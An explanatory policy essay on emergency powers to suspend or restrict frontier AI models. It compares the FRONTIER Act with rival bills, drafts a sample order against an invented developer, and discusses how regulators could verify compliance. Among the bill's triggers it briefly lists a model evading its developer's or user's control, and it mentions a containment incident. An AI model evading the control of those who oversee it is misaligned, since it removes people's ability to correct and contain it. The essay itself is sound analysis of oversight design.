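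European privacy regulators have a narrower power with a longer record of use. The General Data Protection Regulation lets them impose a temporary or permanent limit on the processing of personal data, and Italy's regulator used this power to block ChatGPT in 2023. The power applies only when the fault involves personal data, so it may not cover a model that explains how to grow a pathogen.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

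The most detailed American proposal is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order "suspending or restricting" the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

To use this power, the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute materially to it in one of three ways:

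- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The bill also takes a version of marginal risk into account. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a recipe on a website in its favour, but not the same recipe from a rival's chatbot. This prevents each new model from raising the baseline for the next, but it could also lead to orders that achieve little because rivals' models still provide the same information.

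Once the Secretary has made the finding, the order can restrict particular people, uses or channels of access, and the restriction can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. The Secretary could, for example, suspend fine-tuning for unvetted customers and leave everything else running. The order can also restrict activity inside the company, such as by barring research agents from testing a successor model. Neither Article 93 nor a limit on customers does this well.

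An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the fault. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary could skip the notice but would have to explain why in writing.

A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions written into it, and has 14 days to answer any application to lift it.

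The developer has the least protection at the start. An official appointed by the Secretary may run the hearing, and the Secretary has to show only "adequate evidence". Except for constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until there is a final one. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so if they had been imposed by a provisional order under this bill, they would have ended before any judge could examine the evidence. Provisional orders don't have to be published, but Congress must receive a copy within three days.

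Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation for each day it continues. A developer earning $10 billion a quarter takes in about $110 million a day, so one continuing violation would cost it less than a tenth of that. Executives are likely to worry more about the criminal penalties, which are up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs somebody else to.

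The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent another Fable 5 directive only if the government cited such a risk as its reason. Officials who cited a lesser danger to national security could argue that export controls were still available.

The House received the bill on 23 July 2026 and sent it to two committees. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam hoped for a committee vote in September and, after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, wanted to add rules on containing models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the referral and shows the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

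### Rival proposals

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but Commerce would have to petition a federal court instead of issuing an order itself, and no other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

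According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Commerce would have to prove its case for blocking a model in court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators who had tested the model. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

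An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company has a fair point about courts. It lost two models for weeks to a directive whose evidence it disputed, and presidents have less influence over judges than over cabinet secretaries. But petitioning a court takes time, and a working jailbreak can spread in an afternoon. Letting Commerce act first but requiring it to defend the order before a judge within, say, ten days would largely address both concerns, though neither proposal does this.

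Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and the automation of AI research.

Two other House proposals also focus on emergencies. Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It would include civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose what Jacobs called "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

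| Proposal | Who could restrict a model | Danger required | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees |
| Lieu's bill | Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | Announced in July |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Not introduced, and Anthropic is rewriting part of it |
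| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Outline of 19 November, with bill text to follow |

The proposals also differ over what the states could do. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe it as a floor that states may build on. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. A state power to restrict a faulty model does not obviously fall into any of those three areas, so California could perhaps still create one, though developers would challenge it. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks.

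### High and low thresholds

All four American proposals let officials act only in something close to an emergency. That threshold is reasonable for halting a model but too high for suspending fine-tuning, because officials couldn't use the suspension to deal with faults that come before an emergency.

Section 8 illustrates the problem because it provides the right tools but sets too high a threshold for using them. A coding agent might repeatedly delete customers' files, a companion app might encourage teenagers to harm themselves, or a chatbot might give misleading health advice to thousands of people, harming each of them separately. None of these is likely to injure more than 50 people in a single incident, so the Secretary could not impose even the mildest restriction. The Secretary could not have restricted Grok's image editing either.

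Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Even if the evaluator found the precautions inadequate and recommended corrections, the Secretary could not suspend the risky feature in the meantime unless the risk was also imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly complains that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

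A rough calculation shows why milder measures should need less evidence. Let p be the probability that a fault causes a disaster before the developer repairs it, H the damage the disaster would do, s the share of the risk that a restriction removes, and C the cost of the restriction to everyone else. The restriction is worth imposing if

p × s × H > C

so the lowest probability that justifies it is C / (s × H).

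Suppose the disaster would do $10 billion of damage. Halting the model removes all the risk but costs its users $500 million, so it is justified only if the probability of disaster is above 5 per cent. Suspending fine-tuning removes 60 per cent of the risk and costs $5 million, so it is justified at a probability of about 0.08 per cent, some 60 times lower. Nobody can measure the probability that precisely, and money is a poor measure of deaths, but the two thresholds are so far apart that suspension would still have the lower one even if the estimates were quite wrong. Applying a single high threshold to both measures would therefore delay suspension far too long.

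If a high threshold prevents officials from lawfully ordering a small restriction, they can exaggerate the danger to justify a large one, or ask for the small one informally, as they did with GPT-5.6. A high threshold may therefore lead to more informal requests, which are harder to challenge than orders.

The most serious argument for a high threshold is that the power could be abused. An administration that disliked a company could freeze its new features before every launch by citing some minor fault, since every model has faults. Developers would also find it hard to plan. Mild powers would be used more often than severe ones, so mistakes and favouritism would be more common.

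Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the milder power. It might require evidence that a named safeguard has failed and that the failure could cause serious harm. It would allow only measures on a fixed list, such as suspending fine-tuning, new tools, new resellers or new sign-ups. Each order would last at most 60 days, come with published reasons and go before a judge quickly if the developer objected. These orders could not stop a model's development or withdraw the model from all users. The emergency power would stay as it is for the rare cases that need it.

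Even a well-designed threshold works only if someone notices that it has been crossed. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the federal proposals, and recommendations that California published on 18 November, for assuming that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. A failed safeguard is easier to recognise because a tester can demonstrate the failure.

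### A sample order

The following order deals with the pathogen example, in which customers can retrain a model to answer questions it should refuse. The developer, Larkfield, and its model, Lark 3, are invented.

1. This order covers Lark 3 and every fine-tuned version of it, including versions that customers have already made.
2. It applies to Larkfield's app and API, and to the cloud companies and resellers listed in the annex.
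3. From 24 hours after receiving this order, Larkfield must refuse all new fine-tuning jobs. From 14 days after receiving it, Larkfield must switch off any existing version that has not passed the safety test in the annex.
4. The research groups listed in the annex may continue to fine-tune the model if they keep their versions out of public use. The listed hospitals may run a version that fails the test for up to 45 days, if only their own staff can reach it.
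5. Every seven days, Larkfield must report for each sales channel the number of fine-tuning jobs requested, refused and accepted, and the number of fine-tuned versions still running.
6. The regulator will lift this order within five working days of an independent tester confirming that versions fine-tuned on the annexed training files answer no more than 2 per cent of the annexed harmful requests.
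7. This order expires after 60 days unless the regulator publishes a new finding that the fault remains.

Naming the versions stops Larkfield from evading the order in the most obvious ways, by renaming Lark 3 as Lark 3.1 or saying that a customer's version is a different model. The FRONTIER Act would also cover, by default, any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. This closes a loophole, but it could also block the repaired successor, because developers often use one model to help train the next. The sample order doesn't cover successors, but a regulator worried about them could add any new model that fails the same test.

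The list of sales channels matters because a cloud company may run its own copy of the model. The FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knows of an order and acts together with the developer. A cloud company might deny that it is acting with the developer, so the regulator should send it a copy of the order and state exactly what it must switch off.

Larkfield can use its own systems to check the main criterion, which is whether a fine-tuning job has started. Under an order to "prevent the misuse of fine-tuning", Larkfield would have to guess what its customers intended, and would probably either do too little or shut everyone out.

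Refusing a new job inconveniences a customer who does not yet depend on the result, so a day's notice is enough. Switching off a version that a business already uses could stop its work, so customers get two weeks' notice to find a replacement. During that time, an attacker could also keep using a version made earlier. If inspectors have evidence that somebody is using such a version to plan a poisoning, the order should require the developer to switch it off at once.

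Exemptions are the most likely weak point, because they add a list of exceptions to a simple rule. Someone who cannot fine-tune the model openly has a reason to borrow an exempt researcher's account. Such users are easier to spot if the list is short and each exempt group has a condition attached. If access is limited to hospital staff, for example, a login by anyone else is clearly a breach.

Larkfield's weekly report includes the number of jobs it refused as well as the number it accepted. If Larkfield normally receives 300 jobs a week and reports no refusals, either every customer heard about the order immediately or some jobs are still getting through. Reporting counts also means Larkfield doesn't have to hand over its customers' training files, which may contain patient records.

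The condition for ending the order specifies the files, the questions and the pass mark, so neither side can change the standard partway through. The expiry date protects Larkfield if the regulator loses interest and leaves the order in force. It also gives Larkfield a reason to stall if it thinks the regulator will miss the deadline for renewal. Renewal should therefore be simple where the fault plainly remains, and a failed test from the previous fortnight ought to be enough to justify it.

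### Barred customers at Starling and Monzo

A clear restriction can fail badly after a company accepts it, as happened at two British banks. Both were app-based and had grown faster than their controls against financial crime. They agreed with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) not to open accounts for new high-risk customers while they fixed those controls. Such an agreement is formally voluntary but binding once made.

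| | Starling | Monzo |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the breaches | September 2021 to November 2023 | August 2020 to June 2022 |
| Barred customers taken on | About 49,000, with more than 54,000 accounts | More than 34,000 |
| Fine | £28,959,426 | £21,091,300 |
| Announced | 2 October 2024 | 8 July 2025 |

The fines were also for wider failings, and each includes a 30 per cent discount for settling. Even if Starling's whole fine had been for the barred accounts, it would have come to little more than £500 an account.

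Starling had 3.6 million customers in 2023. The barred ones were only about 1.4 per cent of the total, so total customer numbers would not have revealed the breaches. A bank could turn away most of the people it had promised to bar and still break that promise tens of thousands of times. Similarly, an AI developer that blocks 99 per cent of forbidden fine-tuning jobs might report a steep fall in use while the few people the order was meant to stop still get through.

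A control can also run every day without working properly. In January 2023, Starling discovered that its automated system had been checking customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list since 2017. The system had kept producing results throughout. An AI developer could make the same mistake by blocking new fine-tuning jobs in its main API but forgetting an older version that some customers still use.

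Before its restriction began, Monzo had accepted customers who gave famous London landmarks, such as Buckingham Palace, as their home address. A person reading a few dozen applications might have noticed this, but software that checked only whether an address existed would not have.

Random checks could have found the barred customers much sooner. If they made up 1 per cent of new accounts, a random sample of 300 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. An inspector reading 30 files a day would finish in two weeks, whereas each bank's breaches lasted about two years. This assumes that the files contain enough information to identify a high-risk customer, and a larger sample won't help if the bank never asked the right questions.

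### Logs, audits and cloud companies

An AI regulator has one advantage over the FCA, because a hosted model's developer keeps a record of every request. The logs can show the account, time, model version and type of job, so an inspector could search them for every fine-tuning job that started after the deadline instead of taking a sample.

But the developer keeps those logs and could change them. One safeguard is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it. Changing an old entry then changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator each day, it cannot rewrite last week's records without the regulator being able to tell. It can still leave a job out of the log entirely, so the regulator also needs evidence from another source.

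The cheapest way to get evidence of a breach is a test purchase. The regulator opens ordinary accounts through the app, the API and every listed reseller, then tries to start a forbidden job on each. If any attempt succeeds, the developer has breached the restriction. The test also covers channels that the developer might have forgotten to report. Inspectors should use new accounts and vary their methods, since a developer could learn to recognise the tests.

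Cloud companies also have records, because they bill the developer for computing and bill their own customers for using the model. Suppose Larkfield reports that a model produced 40 billion tokens in a week, but the cloud company's records show enough computing for 60 billion. There may be an innocent explanation, such as testing or idle chips, but Larkfield should have to give it. Hiding a breach would then require both companies to falsify their records so that they match.

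Cloud companies have a conflict of interest, because many resell the developers' models and some are large investors in the developers. They are more useful as a source of billing data than as judges of whether a developer has complied. Their billing data does not cover a developer's own data centres, which the regulator can check only if it can inspect the developer's electricity bills and chip records directly.

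Auditors can check things that a log doesn't record, such as whether staff understood the order. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit, which is too infrequent for an order that lasts 45 days. The Act's licensed evaluators would be more useful, because they could see a very large developer's records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

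The usual worry about auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price, according to Hashim. Licensing helps because a careless evaluator can lose its business. But the FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so fear of losing the licence would have to be their main reason to be careful. For a narrowing order, the regulator could avoid much of the problem by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer.
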